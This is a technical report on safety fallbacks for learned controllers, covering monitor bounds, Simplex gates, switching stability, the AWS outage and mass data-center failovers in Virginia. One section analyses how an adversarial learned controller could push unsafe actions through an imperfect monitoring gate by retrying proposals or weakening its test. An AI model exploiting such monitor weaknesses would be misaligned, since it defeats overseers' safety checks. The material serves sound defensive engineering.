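Engineers often have only a count of test results from which to estimate a monitor's miss rate. Suppose a monitor caught all 300 errors in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when m is just under 1 percent. The test therefore supports an upper bound on m of about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. In general, n errors without a miss support a bound of roughly 3/n at the same confidence.

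Each trial has to be a separate controller error, so 300 video frames of one misread sign count as one trial, and trips without an error don't count. If the controller errs on 1 percent of trips, the engineer needs about 30,000 trips to observe 300 errors. Injecting faults, as in the driving experiment, is much faster, but the bound then applies to those faults and may not hold for errors the controller makes by itself.

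The bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. A storm, a new type of sensor or a retrained controller can change m. The test also doesn't measure b. If the backup fails in 5 percent of calls, the bracket could still be as high as 0.0595.

### A safer controller in a less safe car

Retraining can reverse the result of an improvement. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions during training. A separate monitor measured the distance to obstacles with a laser sensor and could apply the emergency brake. It used no machine learning and stayed the same throughout.

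Each version drove through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, and each scenario ended when the version crashed or reached its destination. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the crashes and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds. They define the monitor's coverage as the share of crashes this prevented. Missed obstacles, late warnings and weak braking all reduce coverage, so it corresponds to (1 − m)(1 − b). The bracket in the formula is one minus the coverage.

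| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| Normal | 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, version 5 crashed 26 percent less often than version 2 without the monitor, but 18 percent more often with it. An engineer who assumed that the coverage measured with version 2 still applied to version 5 would have underestimated the crash rate by an average of 39 percent across all traffic conditions.

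Like the active grid agent, a better-trained controller can leave harder errors for its monitor, but this alone does not make the car less safe, because the controller also makes fewer errors. The car becomes less safe only if the new version makes more errors of some kind that the monitor handles badly. To capture this, a simulation needs a separate q, m and b for each kind of error and must add up the results. Retraining then changes the values of q, while m and b can stay the same if the kinds are narrow enough.

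The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. It followed only one sequence of training, and even the best version of the controller crashed about once every three and a half kilometers without the monitor. The test also could not record crashes caused by unnecessary braking. Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge these limits and conclude only that engineers have to test the controller and monitor together after every change.

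Tsai and Hariri's results also vary with the controller. Their monitor detected 59 percent of mission faults with the rule-based planner and 89 percent in a small pilot of 36 runs with a learned one. The two sets of runs were not the same, so the controller may not explain all of the difference.

### A second channel that may be perfect

Safety engineers have long had a similar problem with systems that contain two separate programs, or channels. A demand that is difficult for one channel is often difficult for the other, so engineers can't simply multiply the two failure rates. If each channel fails once in a thousand demands, both can fail together much more often than once in a million.

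Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is allowed. Channel A is ordinary software that presumably contains faults. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analyzed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail on any demand. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state by itself. As Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, summarize the result:

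probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ (probability that A fails on it) × (probability that B is not perfect).

The system cannot fail if B is perfect, and at worst an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. The two can be multiplied because whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design and does not vary with the demand. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

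To apply this to a fallback, the modeler has to treat the monitor and the backup together as channel B, since the backup can help only if the monitor triggers it. The bound is then q times the probability that this combination is imperfect. It suits a fallback that comes with a proof, like the one for the solar inverter, where the remaining doubt is whether the proof's assumptions hold in the real microgrid. If q is 1 percent and an engineer puts the probability that the assumptions don't hold at 5 percent, the chance of failure is at most 0.05 percent.

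The bound does not suit an out-of-distribution detector with known misses. The probability that such a detector is imperfect is one, so the bound reduces to q and gives no credit for the fallback.

The multiplication also assumes that the two probabilities are known. In practice they are estimates, and the same cause can make both too low. Suppose there is an even chance that a project was badly managed. If it was, A fails on 2 percent of demands and B has a 20 percent chance of being imperfect. Otherwise, both figures are zero. Multiplying the averages, 1 percent and 10 percent, gives 0.1 percent. The correct bound is 0.2 percent, because a badly managed project has a bound of 0.4 percent and there is an even chance of having one.

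*Conservative bounds for the pfd* considers a system with two software channels that different teams developed independently. It starts with a deliberately cautious failure probability for the whole system and revises it after a number of demands without a failure. This evidence applies to the system as it was during those demands, so it is of limited use for a controller that engineers keep retraining.

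### A bound for every possible controller

Terrosi and colleagues' result seems to contradict the main attraction of Simplex, that engineers can replace the learned controller without repeating the safety proof. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) explains when such a replacement is safe. The paper is marked as draft 0.5 and contains proofs but no experiments.

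They consider a gate between the learned controller and the plant. Before each decision, the gate calculates a set of permitted actions. If the controller proposes one of these, the plant carries it out, and otherwise the backup takes over. Wan and colleagues prove that

probability of a safety violation ≤ Γ + Σε + η

for every possible controller, including one that knows the permitted set and deliberately looks for its weaknesses. The three terms describe the rest of the system:

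- Γ is the chance that the true state of the plant is ever outside the range that the gate considers possible.
- ε is the chance, at each step, that the gate permits an action that is unsafe for some state in that range. The bound adds this up over all steps.
- η is the chance that the safety proof for the backup and the permitted actions does not hold.

With the solar inverter's control period of 3.2 milliseconds, a one-in-a-million chance per step sums to more than 1 over an hour, which makes the bound on the probability meaningless. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a gate that calculates the permitted set by a fixed rule instead of random sampling, which makes ε zero. Simplex with perfect measurements is then a special case in which only η remains.

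The theorem requires every permitted action to be safe, so a gate that tests each proposal with a small chance of error does not satisfy it. Suppose every available action is unsafe and the gate wrongly accepts 5 percent of proposals. If the errors are independent, a controller that keeps proposing new actions until one is accepted has a 40 percent chance of getting an unsafe action through within 10 attempts and a 92 percent chance within 50. If the same mistake affects every test, the chance stays at 5 percent however many attempts the controller makes. Independence therefore makes the monitor look worse here, the opposite of its effect in the earlier case.

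The gate must also be the controller's only way to affect the plant, and the controller must not be able to weaken the gate's test. For example, a rule that skips the test whenever the controller reports high confidence would break the guarantee.

The braking monitor did not meet these conditions. It could not prevent a crash in every situation the controller might create, so its coverage was an average over the errors of one version of the controller. A bound for every controller has to hold even for a controller that always makes the errors the monitor handles worst. Sinha and colleagues' calibration has the same limit, because it uses faults recorded with one controller. Wan and colleagues point out that this kind of calibration does not by itself cover other controllers.

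Their second theorem shows what poor measurements cost. Suppose that an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another, and that the gate's measurements barely distinguish the two. Let α be the gate's risk of permitting an unsafe action in the second state, β the chance that it refuses the safe action in the first, and δ the total variation distance between the measurements in the two states. Then

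α + β + δ ≥ 1.

With δ = 0.1 and a permitted risk of 1 percent, the gate must refuse the safe action at least 89 percent of the time. A better algorithm cannot avoid this, but the engineer can install better sensors, prove in advance that the dangerous state cannot occur, or use only actions that are safe in both states.

The theorem covers a single gate. Wan and colleagues warn that the calculation would have to be redone for several gates on separate channels, as in a region where every inverter has its own gate. The sum of the individual bounds would be an upper bound on the chance that any inverter fails, provided each safety proof holds whatever the neighboring inverters do. The droop controller's certificate does not meet that condition. Even a valid sum would not show how many inverters might fail together.

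## The moment of switching, and failovers that repeat

A failover that happens in time can still disturb the plant, because the two controllers' outputs rarely match at the moment of the switch. The disturbance from one unit is usually small, but it adds up if many units switch together and repeats if a unit keeps switching back and forth.

### The jump in output

In an invented example, a power unit's backup is a proportional-integral controller, a type very common in industry. The controller's output is the sum of two terms. The proportional term depends on the present error, the gap between the target and the measurement. The integral term is a stored value that keeps changing as long as an error remains, so it reflects past errors.

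Suppose the learned controller is commanding 0.80 of rated power when the decision module switches to the backup. The backup's proportional term is 0.05 and its stored integral is 0.50, so its first command is 0.55. The unit's output drops by 0.25 of rated power, although nothing in the plant has changed.

If 1,000 MW of identical units switch together, the grid loses 250 MW at once. If the units ramp down over a minute instead, the loss is about 4 MW per second, and other power stations have time to respond. The similarity of the units matters as much as the ramp. If the output of a thousand 1 MW units jumped up or down at random, the total would typically change by only about 8 MW.

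The stored integral is wrong because the backup has not been in control. If the backup keeps adding up errors while it waits, its output cannot correct them, and the integral can drift to its limit. If it stops adding, the integral is left over from the last time it ran. Some backups outside power systems also store an integral. The one in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) steers a spacecraft by its current tracking error and the integral of past errors.

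### Bumpless transfer and its conflict with safety

The usual remedy is *bumpless transfer*, which sets the incoming controller's stored values so that its first output matches the outgoing controller's last one. In the example, the backup's integral becomes 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. The output starts at 0.80, then moves gradually to the level the backup would have set.

A controller with several stored values needs a more general method. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) chooses the values for which the new controller's hypothetical past inputs and outputs come closest to the real ones. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) instead has both controllers calculate only changes in output and feed them into one shared integrator. In its experiment, the output did not jump at a switch, even during a transient.

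*Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) states that many bumpless methods need a precise model of the plant, and instead initializes the new controller from recorded data. This is attractive for a fallback because a damaged plant may no longer match its model.

The drawback is that bumpless transfer starts the backup from the output of the controller that the decision module has just rejected. If 0.80 is the dangerous level, the backup begins by repeating it. If the gap between 0.80 and 0.55 then shrinks with a time constant of ten seconds, the output is still 0.64 after ten seconds. The solar inverter's switch came about 9 milliseconds before a violation, so a correction this slow would have been useless there.

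Bumpless transfer can also invalidate the safety proof. The stored integral is part of the system's state, and a proof for a backup that starts with an integral of 0.50 doesn't cover one that starts at 0.75. One compromise is to match the old output as closely as possible using an integral the proof covers. If the proof covers integrals up to 0.60, the first output is 0.65 and the jump shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15. A thousand megawatts of these units would then drop by 150 MW.

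Another option is to blend the controllers. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, review designs that use

u = (1 − σ)u_learned + σu_backup,

where σ rises from 0 to 1 as the plant approaches the limit of safe operation. This gives smoother commands than a switch. But the two controllers can cancel each other out, the combination is hard to prove safe, and a cautious σ brings in the backup before it is necessary.

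Designers therefore have to decide which disturbance is worse. In a circuit example in *Finite-time and bumpless transfer control of asynchronously switched systems* (2024), ordinary switching produced abrupt changes that could burn out components. But a jump is preferable if the plant can tolerate it and the learned controller's command is dangerous.

### Two stable controllers can be unstable together

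Repeated switching can do more harm than would be expected from the individual jumps. Alternating between two controllers can drive the plant further and further from its target, even if each controller would bring it there on its own.

We can picture the plant's state as a point that should return to a target. On its own, each controller would bring the point back along a stretched spiral, on which it sometimes moves away before it comes closer. If the switch always happens when the point is far out, the next spiral starts there and can carry it out further, and neither controller runs long enough to bring it back to the target.

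Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, showed that the plant still settles if the switching is slow enough on average. They use Lyapunov functions, the same energy-like quantities from which Damare and colleagues built the droop controller's certificate. Each controller p has its own function V_p(x) of the state x, and two constants apply to all of them:

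- λ₀ describes the decay. While controller p is in charge, V_p shrinks at a rate of at least 2λ₀, so after a time t it is at most e^(−2λ₀t) times its starting value.
- μ describes the growth at a switch. For any state x and any two controllers p and q, V_p(x) ≤ μV_q(x). The state itself need not jump, but a different function now measures it, and the measured value can be up to μ times larger.

The number of switches N between times s and t must satisfy

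N ≤ N₀ + (t − s)/τ_D,

where τ_D is the *average dwell time* and N₀, the chatter bound, allows a limited number of switches in quick succession.

Over a period of length T, the decay multiplies V by at most e^(−2λ₀T) and the switches multiply it by at most μ^N. With the limit on N, this gives

V(T) ≤ μ^(N₀) e^((ln μ/τ_D − 2λ₀)T) V(0).

The right-hand side shrinks to zero if

τ_D > ln μ/(2λ₀).

For example, if V decays at 0.5 per second and can grow fourfold at a switch, then 2λ₀ = 0.5 and μ = 4, so switches must average more than 2.8 seconds apart. If they come every 2 seconds, V falls to 37 percent between switches and can then quadruple, so it can rise 47 percent with each switch. After ten switches it could be almost 48 times as large. If they come every 4 seconds, V shrinks by at least 46 percent per switch.

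The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a plant that switches faster may still be stable. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, show that the condition can require longer waits than necessary when every wait has a fixed minimum length. They also show by counterexample that a minimum wait that guarantees stability may not guarantee it if the waits meet that minimum only on average.

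Stability also doesn't guarantee safety. With N₀ = 5 and μ = 4, a burst of five switches could multiply V by 1,024 before it decays. A voltage can leave its permitted band before it settles.

A larger problem for fallbacks is that the theorem requires every controller to be stable, which nobody has proved for the learned one. A modeler can allow for this by assuming that V grows at a rate a under the learned controller and decays at a rate b under the backup. Each cycle has two switches, so V shrinks over a full cycle if

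time on the backup > (a × time on the learned controller + 2 ln μ)/b.

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.5 per second and μ = 4, the backup must run for at least 6.5 seconds per cycle if the learned controller runs for five. When the measurements and the switching signal are delayed, Vu and Morgansen's *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays* guarantees stability only if the delays stay below certain limits and the average dwell time is long enough.

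### When to return to the learned controller

The return rule determines how often these disturbances repeat. It also determines how much harm a false alarm does, because the unit stays on its backup until the rule lets it return.

Suppose that 1,000 units each have one false alarm per day of operation under the learned controller, on average. The number on backup then depends almost entirely on the return rule:

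| Return rule | Assumed time on the backup | Average number of units on backup |
|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 1 second | 0.01 |
| Minimum dwell time | 12.45 seconds | 0.14 |
| Manual reset | 4 hours | 143 |
| Never return | unlimited | 632 after a day, 999 after a week |

Permanent failover rules out repeated switching, but it eventually removes the learned controller from service even if every alarm is false. Manual reset lets a person look for the cause before the learned controller resumes. The delay depends on the staff available, and four hours is optimistic if hundreds of units need a reset on the same day.

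*Hysteresis* sets a stricter threshold for returning than for failing over. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) gives the example of a ventilation damper that opens fully when carbon dioxide exceeds 900 parts per million and stays fully open until the level falls to 800. This prevents rapid switching around 900, but the level still rises above 900 before each full opening. Damare and colleagues' heuristic for the microgrid also waits for the plant to move away from the danger before switching back.

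A minimum dwell time instead keeps the unit on its backup for a fixed period. According to *Adaptive Control* (2024), too short a period may lead to instability, and too long a one makes the system slow to respond. *Robust output stabilization* (2009) compares the two rules and finds that hysteresis can permit a high rate of switching, while the plant can drift far during an enforced wait. For a fallback, the minimum should therefore apply only to the return to the learned controller, since a failover to the backup must be possible at any time.

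Hespanha and Morse proved that one kind of hysteresis limits the average rate of switching even when measurements are noisy. In their design, the system switches controllers only when another controller's error score is better than the current one's by a fixed percentage.

### What a long wait costs

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed dwell time on a simulated delivery robot that had to stay within one meter of its path. The learned controller was trained with reinforcement learning, and the backup was a simple steering rule with a top speed of 0.5 meters per second.

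To choose the dwell time, they simulated the backup from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths. The longest recovery from any state in its safe region took 12.45 seconds, or 249 control periods, and they made this the minimum for every failover. The results on a square track show the cost:

| Controller | Average speed (m/s) | Largest deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 0.730 | 1.375 |
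| Backup alone | 0.490 | 0.539 |
| Learned controller with fallback | 0.492 | 0.708 |

The fallback kept the robot within its limit but eliminated almost all of the learned controller's extra speed. At the backup's top speed, the robot covers about 6 meters in 12.45 seconds. The sides of the track were only 7.5 or 10 meters long, so one failover at a corner could last for most of the next side. On a gently curving track, where the fallback was apparently seldom needed, the robot was as fast as with the learned controller alone.

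The same group's 2026 robot uses its state to decide when to return control to the learned controller. It calculates a Lyapunov function V for the backup and returns control once V ≤ αc, where c marks the edge of a region in which the backup reliably converges and α is a hysteresis ratio of at most 1. In three runs on an urban test track, the backup took over three times, for at most 1.05 seconds, not counting activations at the start and end of the track. The learned controller and track differed from those of 2025, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a rule that depends on the state avoids imposing the worst-case wait every time.

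In one false alarm, the robot's software replanned the path, which suddenly changed its estimated curvature, and the decision module switched to the backup for a single 50-millisecond period. With the earlier rule, the robot would have stayed on the backup for 12.45 seconds.

Jäger and colleagues argue that their rule makes dwell times unnecessary because the plant is stable inside the region however often control switches. This claim is too strong, since it requires the learned controller to reduce V as well, which they do not show. The decision module's test of each new action gives better protection. They also found that varying α from 0.8 to 1.0 made no systematic difference to the robot's deviation from its path, but they did not report how the number of switches changed, which hysteresis is mainly supposed to affect.

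### Fewer false alarms and staggered returns

Some false alarms occur because the safety proof covers only part of the region from which the backup can recover, so the decision module calls the backup earlier than necessary. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce these alarms while the system runs. After a failover, their program analyzes the state that the rejected command would have produced. If it can prove that the backup is safe from that state, it adds the state to the known recoverable region, and the decision module accepts the same command next time. If not, it tries to find a short sequence of commands that leads from that state back into the region.

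A persistent fault needs a different remedy, because the unit will fail over again after every return. The designer can limit how often the unit returns within a set period and require a manual reset once it reaches that limit. Some data centers similarly count grid disturbances and stay on backup power after several.

A fixed dwell time also makes units that failed over together return together. In the invented example, the 1,000 MW of units would drop by 250 MW and could rise by the same amount 12.45 seconds later. A random extra wait of up to a minute would slow the rise to about 4 MW per second.

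### False alarms that removed working capacity at Amazon

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, shows what false alarms and repeated switching can do on a large scale. It affected the Northern Virginia region on October 19 and 20, 2025. Conventional software, not a learned controller, was checking the health of equipment and removing anything that seemed to have failed.

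AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to a database service called DynamoDB. Two copies of an automation program were updating its entries in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One copy, which was unusually slow, checked at the start that its plan was newer than the previous one, but the other copy installed a much newer plan before the slow copy applied its own. The old plan overwrote the newer one, and a clean-up process then deleted the old plan along with every address for the service. A decision module that tests an outdated measurement has the same weakness.

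Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 AM Pacific time, but the system that manages physical servers then tried to re-establish contact with a very large number of them at once. The attempts timed out and went back into the queue, so the system made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of its components. New virtual servers were starting again by 5:28 AM, but a backlog delayed their network settings.

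This delay led to the false alarms. Amazon's Network Load Balancer uses machines called nodes to distribute incoming connections among servers, and a separate system regularly checks the nodes. That system brought new virtual servers into service before their network settings had fully arrived, so some checks failed even though the node and the servers behind it were healthy.

The check results alternated between failure and success. The software removed the node or server from DNS after a failed check and restored it after the next successful one. In fallback terms, the return rule had too little hysteresis for this fault.

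The alternation then increased the load on the checking system and delayed further checks, which triggered automatic failover between Availability Zones, Amazon's separate groups of data centers within a region. The failover took more capacity out of service for load balancers that used several zones, and customers had connection errors when the remaining capacity could not carry their load.

Amazon's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, engineers disabled the automatic failover triggered by health checks, and all the healthy nodes and servers came back into service. AWS reports that this resolved the connection errors. The engineers accepted the risk that a node that really failed would stay in service until they turned automatic failover back on at 2:09 PM, after the virtual servers had recovered.

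That was a reasonable choice, as an invented example shows. Three zones each carry a third of the load, and each can carry up to 40 percent. Removing one zone leaves capacity for 80 percent of the load, so 20 percent of connections fail whether the alarm was true or false. Keeping the zone causes no failures if the alarm was false, but about 33 percent of connections fail if it was true. Removing the zone is therefore better only if the alarm is more than 60 percent likely to be true. If each zone could carry half the load, removing one would cause no failures, and the software could safely act on every alarm.

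False alarms also did damage that a later successful check could not undo. From 7:04 AM, failed health checks caused software to shut down some of the servers behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on demand. Amazon could not replace them normally because it still had trouble starting new servers. A simulation should therefore distinguish failovers that only redirect traffic from those that also shut down equipment.

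One fallback also failed to trigger during the outage. The customer support website switched to another region as planned, but a system that supplied account information was returning invalid answers. The website was designed to bypass that system only if it failed to answer, so it accepted the invalid answers and locked out legitimate users.

Amazon is adding what it calls velocity control, which limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover between zones. This caps the damage from false alarms but leaves some equipment in service after a real failure. A limit on each load balancer may not limit the total capacity removed if thousands of them react to the same faulty checks.

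Amazon's account, published three days after the outage, did not explain why the recovery took so long, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* notes. It also doesn't say how many false alarms occurred or how many nodes were removed. The case is good evidence for the mechanism, but a modeler cannot use it to estimate a false alarm rate.

### Parameters and time steps

These processes run on time scales from milliseconds for the jump in output to hours for a manual reset. The time steps below are starting points, and a modeler should check that halving the step does not change the result.

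| What to simulate | Suitable time step |
|---|---|
| The learned controller's last command and the backup's stored values | One control period: 3.2 milliseconds for the solar inverter, 50 for the robot |
| Delay before the plant responds to the backup | One control period, or less if the equipment reacts faster |
| Decay rate 2λ₀ and growth factor μ | None: calculate them beforehand from the controllers' equations |
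| Hysteresis band and measurement noise | The interval between measurements |
| Total change in power during a one-minute ramp | One second |
| Minimum dwell time of about 12 seconds, with any random extra wait | One second |
| False alarms, and how many units each one affects | None: draw the times at random and process each as an event |
| Health checks, spare capacity and any limit on removals | The interval between checks |
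| Manual resets and the number of staff | One minute |

The delay before the plant responds is easy to underestimate. Jäger and colleagues' 2026 decision module at first predicted the robot's state one control period ahead. That kept the robot within one meter of its path in 4,000 idealized simulation runs with a faulty controller. When the simulation included wheel slip and sensor noise, the robot strayed by up to 3.3 meters, and the real robot strayed by up to 11.4 meters in tests. Only a prediction 15 periods (0.75 seconds) ahead kept the real robot within one meter of its path in every configuration.

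The interval between health checks is just as important for an outage like Amazon's. If a node passes every second check and the simulation records only every second result, the node will seem permanently healthy or broken. The simulation will miss the repeated switching and the extra load it puts on the checking system.

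## Data centers in Northern Virginia that moved to backup power together

About 1,500 MW of data center load left the grid on July 10, 2024, and about 3,800 MW on July 22, 2026, each time in under two minutes. In both events, conventional protection equipment detected a grid disturbance and moved the data centers to their own batteries and generators. No learned controller was involved, but the events are useful because they show a mass failover at full scale. In fallback terms, the grid is the normal supply, the batteries and generators are the backup, and the protection equipment is the decision module.

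### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

The 2024 event began at about 7 PM, when a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Circuit breakers at both ends of the line opened to isolate the fault. Most faults on overhead lines clear on their own, so breakers usually close again automatically after a short wait and reopen if the fault is still there. The breakers at each end of this line closed again three times, and because the fault was permanent, the voltage in the surrounding area dropped each time.

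The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for high-voltage grids in the United States and much of Canada, investigated. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, gives the time and length of each dip:

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length (milliseconds) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
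| 1 | 0.0 | 42 | Arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends reclose |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | End A recloses |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | End B recloses |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | End A recloses |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | End B recloses |

During the dips, the voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of its normal value (0.25 to 0.40 "per unit"), but only for a third of a second in total. The line's protection worked correctly all six times.

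All of the roughly 1,500 MW of lost load came from data centers whose own controls had moved them to backup power. The utility's equipment disconnected no customers. About 1,260 MW dropped off the grid at the third voltage dip and did not return for hours.

A sudden loss of load leaves the grid with too much generation, so frequency rises. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. The frequency reached 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle back to 60. The voltage reached 1.07 per unit, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which support voltage. NERC judged that neither value was dangerous but warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centers.

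### A counter with a latch

A data center's first protection against a voltage dip is its uninterruptible power supply (UPS). The common battery type takes over the load as soon as the voltage drops and returns it to the grid when the voltage recovers, usually within milliseconds. Another type uses a flywheel to keep a generator turning while a diesel engine starts, and an operator typically has to return the load to the grid by hand.

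NERC learned from data center owners that many sites also had a counter, which typically moves the site to backup power after three voltage disturbances within one minute. The site then stays on backup until someone reconnects it manually. The counter therefore combines a trigger that depends on past events with latching. This explains why most of the sustained loss came at the third dip, even though the first two were not obviously milder.

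The rule is easy to write down. Let t_k be the time of dip k. A counter that requires N dips within W seconds moves the site to backup at the first dip for which

t_k − t_(k−N+1) ≤ W.

For N = 3 and W = 60, the third dip meets the condition because it came 15.9 seconds after the first. Applying other settings to the same six dips gives very different results:

| Dips required | Window (seconds) | When the site moves to backup |
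|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | Third dip |
| 4 | 60 | Fourth dip |
| 5 | 60 | Never |
| 3 | 15 | Never |
| 6 | 90 | Sixth dip |

The site would have stayed on the grid if its counter had used a window of 15 seconds instead of 60, or had required two more dips before switching to backup power. The utility could also have prevented the switch by starting each round of reclosing more than a minute after the previous one. A counter with the typical setting would then never have reached three, but customers would have waited longer for the line to return after a temporary fault. NERC recommends that grid companies consider this kind of load loss when they configure reclosing.

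A load model without memory would not reproduce this behavior. Such a model calculates a site's demand from the present voltage, perhaps disconnecting the site after any dip longer than a set limit. The second dip lasted 66 milliseconds and the third only 58, so a limit short enough to disconnect the site at the third dip would already have disconnected it at the second.

Two trip settings available to planners show how wrong a simulation's result can be. *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a POWER Magazine commentary by Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, reports both. Where a site's settings are in doubt, the Texas grid operator ERCOT tells planners to assume that the site trips after 20 milliseconds below 0.75 per unit voltage and does not recover during the simulation. An illustrative setting in a NERC alert trips the site after 30 seconds below 0.85 per unit. Applied to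 the 2024 voltage dips, the ERCOT assumption would remove every data center at the first dip, while the NERC setting would remove none.

The simulation's time step also affects whether and when a counter triggers. The first two dips fell within the same second, so a simulation that records only whether each second contained a dip would count them as one. The typical counter would then trigger at the fourth dip instead of the third, more than five seconds late. A simulation that samples the voltage once a second would probably miss all six dips. It is simpler to process each dip as an event with a time, depth and length, and to store the recent ones for every site.

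### Two waves on July 22, 2026

The second event began when a conductor pulled out of its metal sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line owned by Dominion Energy, the utility that serves much of Virginia. The conductor apparently came loose because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from Dominion and from PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states. The protection again cleared every fault correctly, in two or three cycles of the alternating current (about 33 to 50 milliseconds).

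| Time (AM) | Event in Dominion's timeline |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | Line opens, recloses immediately and opens again |
| 7:56:25 | One end recloses and opens |
| 7:56:30 | The other end recloses and opens |
| 7:56:33 | 2,970 MW of load leaves |
| 7:57:25 | First end recloses and locks out |
| 7:57:30 | Other end recloses and locks out |
| 7:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW leaves, and a capacitor bank opens |

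The reclosing attempts came 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the first fault, which matches the 2024 schedule to within a second. A counter set to three dips in a minute would have reached its limit at 7:56:25, eight seconds before the recorded loss. Counters may therefore have contributed again, but neither company has attributed the loss to them. In its presentation, PJM said only that the way the sites respond to voltage disturbances probably caused the loss.

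In *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, an August article on its news site, PJM Inside Lines, PJM attributes the second wave of disconnections to high voltage caused by the first. If so, a simulation would have to recalculate the voltage after every group of data centers disconnects and test the remaining sites again.

The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. A capacitor bank opened in the same second as the second wave, two more opened over the next 34 seconds, and Dominion then connected two reactors, which lower the voltage. These events all fit a grid whose voltage was too high. But the second wave came 67 seconds after the first and only ten seconds after the last reclosing attempt, so some sites may have had counters that allowed more dips. A counter set to five dips in 90 seconds, for example, would have reached its limit at 7:57:25.

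PJM's load record doesn't quite fit the timeline either. It shows total load falling from 99,984 MW at 7:55:40 to 96,205 MW at 7:56:45, a drop of 3,779 MW, but by Dominion's timeline only the first 2,970 MW had left the grid by then. The companies may have used different clocks or measuring methods, or ordinary demand may have fallen at the same time. A modeler who wants to reproduce the event should run it both with a high-voltage trigger and with mixed counter settings, because the published data don't show which mattered more.

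The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, which is 290 MW more than PJM's net drop and 200 MW more than the 3,869 MW that Dominion measured in its zone. Some sites may have returned to the grid after the first wave and left again in the second, which would count them twice in the sum but once in the net figure. The gap could also come from measuring at different times. A study should state whether its cascade size is the sum of all departures or the largest net loss. It should also name the area it measures, because the same event removed about 4 percent of PJM's load but 22 percent of the load in Dominion's zone.

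### A grid that coped

Frequency rose to 60.092 Hz, a deviation about twice that of 2024. PJM told power stations to reduce output and brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes; the standard allows 30 minutes. In its August account, PJM reported no significant effects on the grid's reliability.

In November, PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) used stronger terms, calling such transfers "serious threats" to reliability, although operators had managed them safely. The two accounts are compatible, because the August one describes the outcome and the November one describes the risk, but PJM wrote the November account to support its request for new rules. For a modeler, the August account is better evidence of what happened, which was a loss of 3,800 MW with no wider collapse.

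Dominion found that one data center had fed current back into the fault on three of the attempts. A simulation that treats every failover as an instant and complete disconnection from the grid would leave this out.

In 2026 the customers moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes, while most of the load lost in 2024 stayed off the grid for hours. Because a sudden return can disturb the grid again, NERC wants operating agreements with large customers to limit how fast they reconnect.

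### Shared causes and the beta factor

The 2024 and 2026 events were *common-cause failovers*. An engineer who multiplied the failover probabilities of individual sites, as if the sites failed over independently, would have judged both events practically impossible.

According to Savalia, builders copied one reference design from campus to campus, and "correlated design produced correlated tripping". Each setting made sense for its own site, because switching to a battery costs almost nothing and losing a rack of servers is expensive. But thousands of devices with nearly the same settings measured the same dips. He notes that nobody had coordinated the settings with the utility's reclosing schedule.

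Reliability engineers have a simple way to represent this, the *beta-factor model*. Let p be the probability that a unit fails over in some period, and let β be the share of that probability that comes from a cause common to all units. With probability βp the common cause occurs and every unit fails over. Otherwise, each unit fails over independently with probability (1 − β)p. For n units, the probability that all of them fail over is

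βp + (1 − βp)[(1 − β)p]ⁿ.

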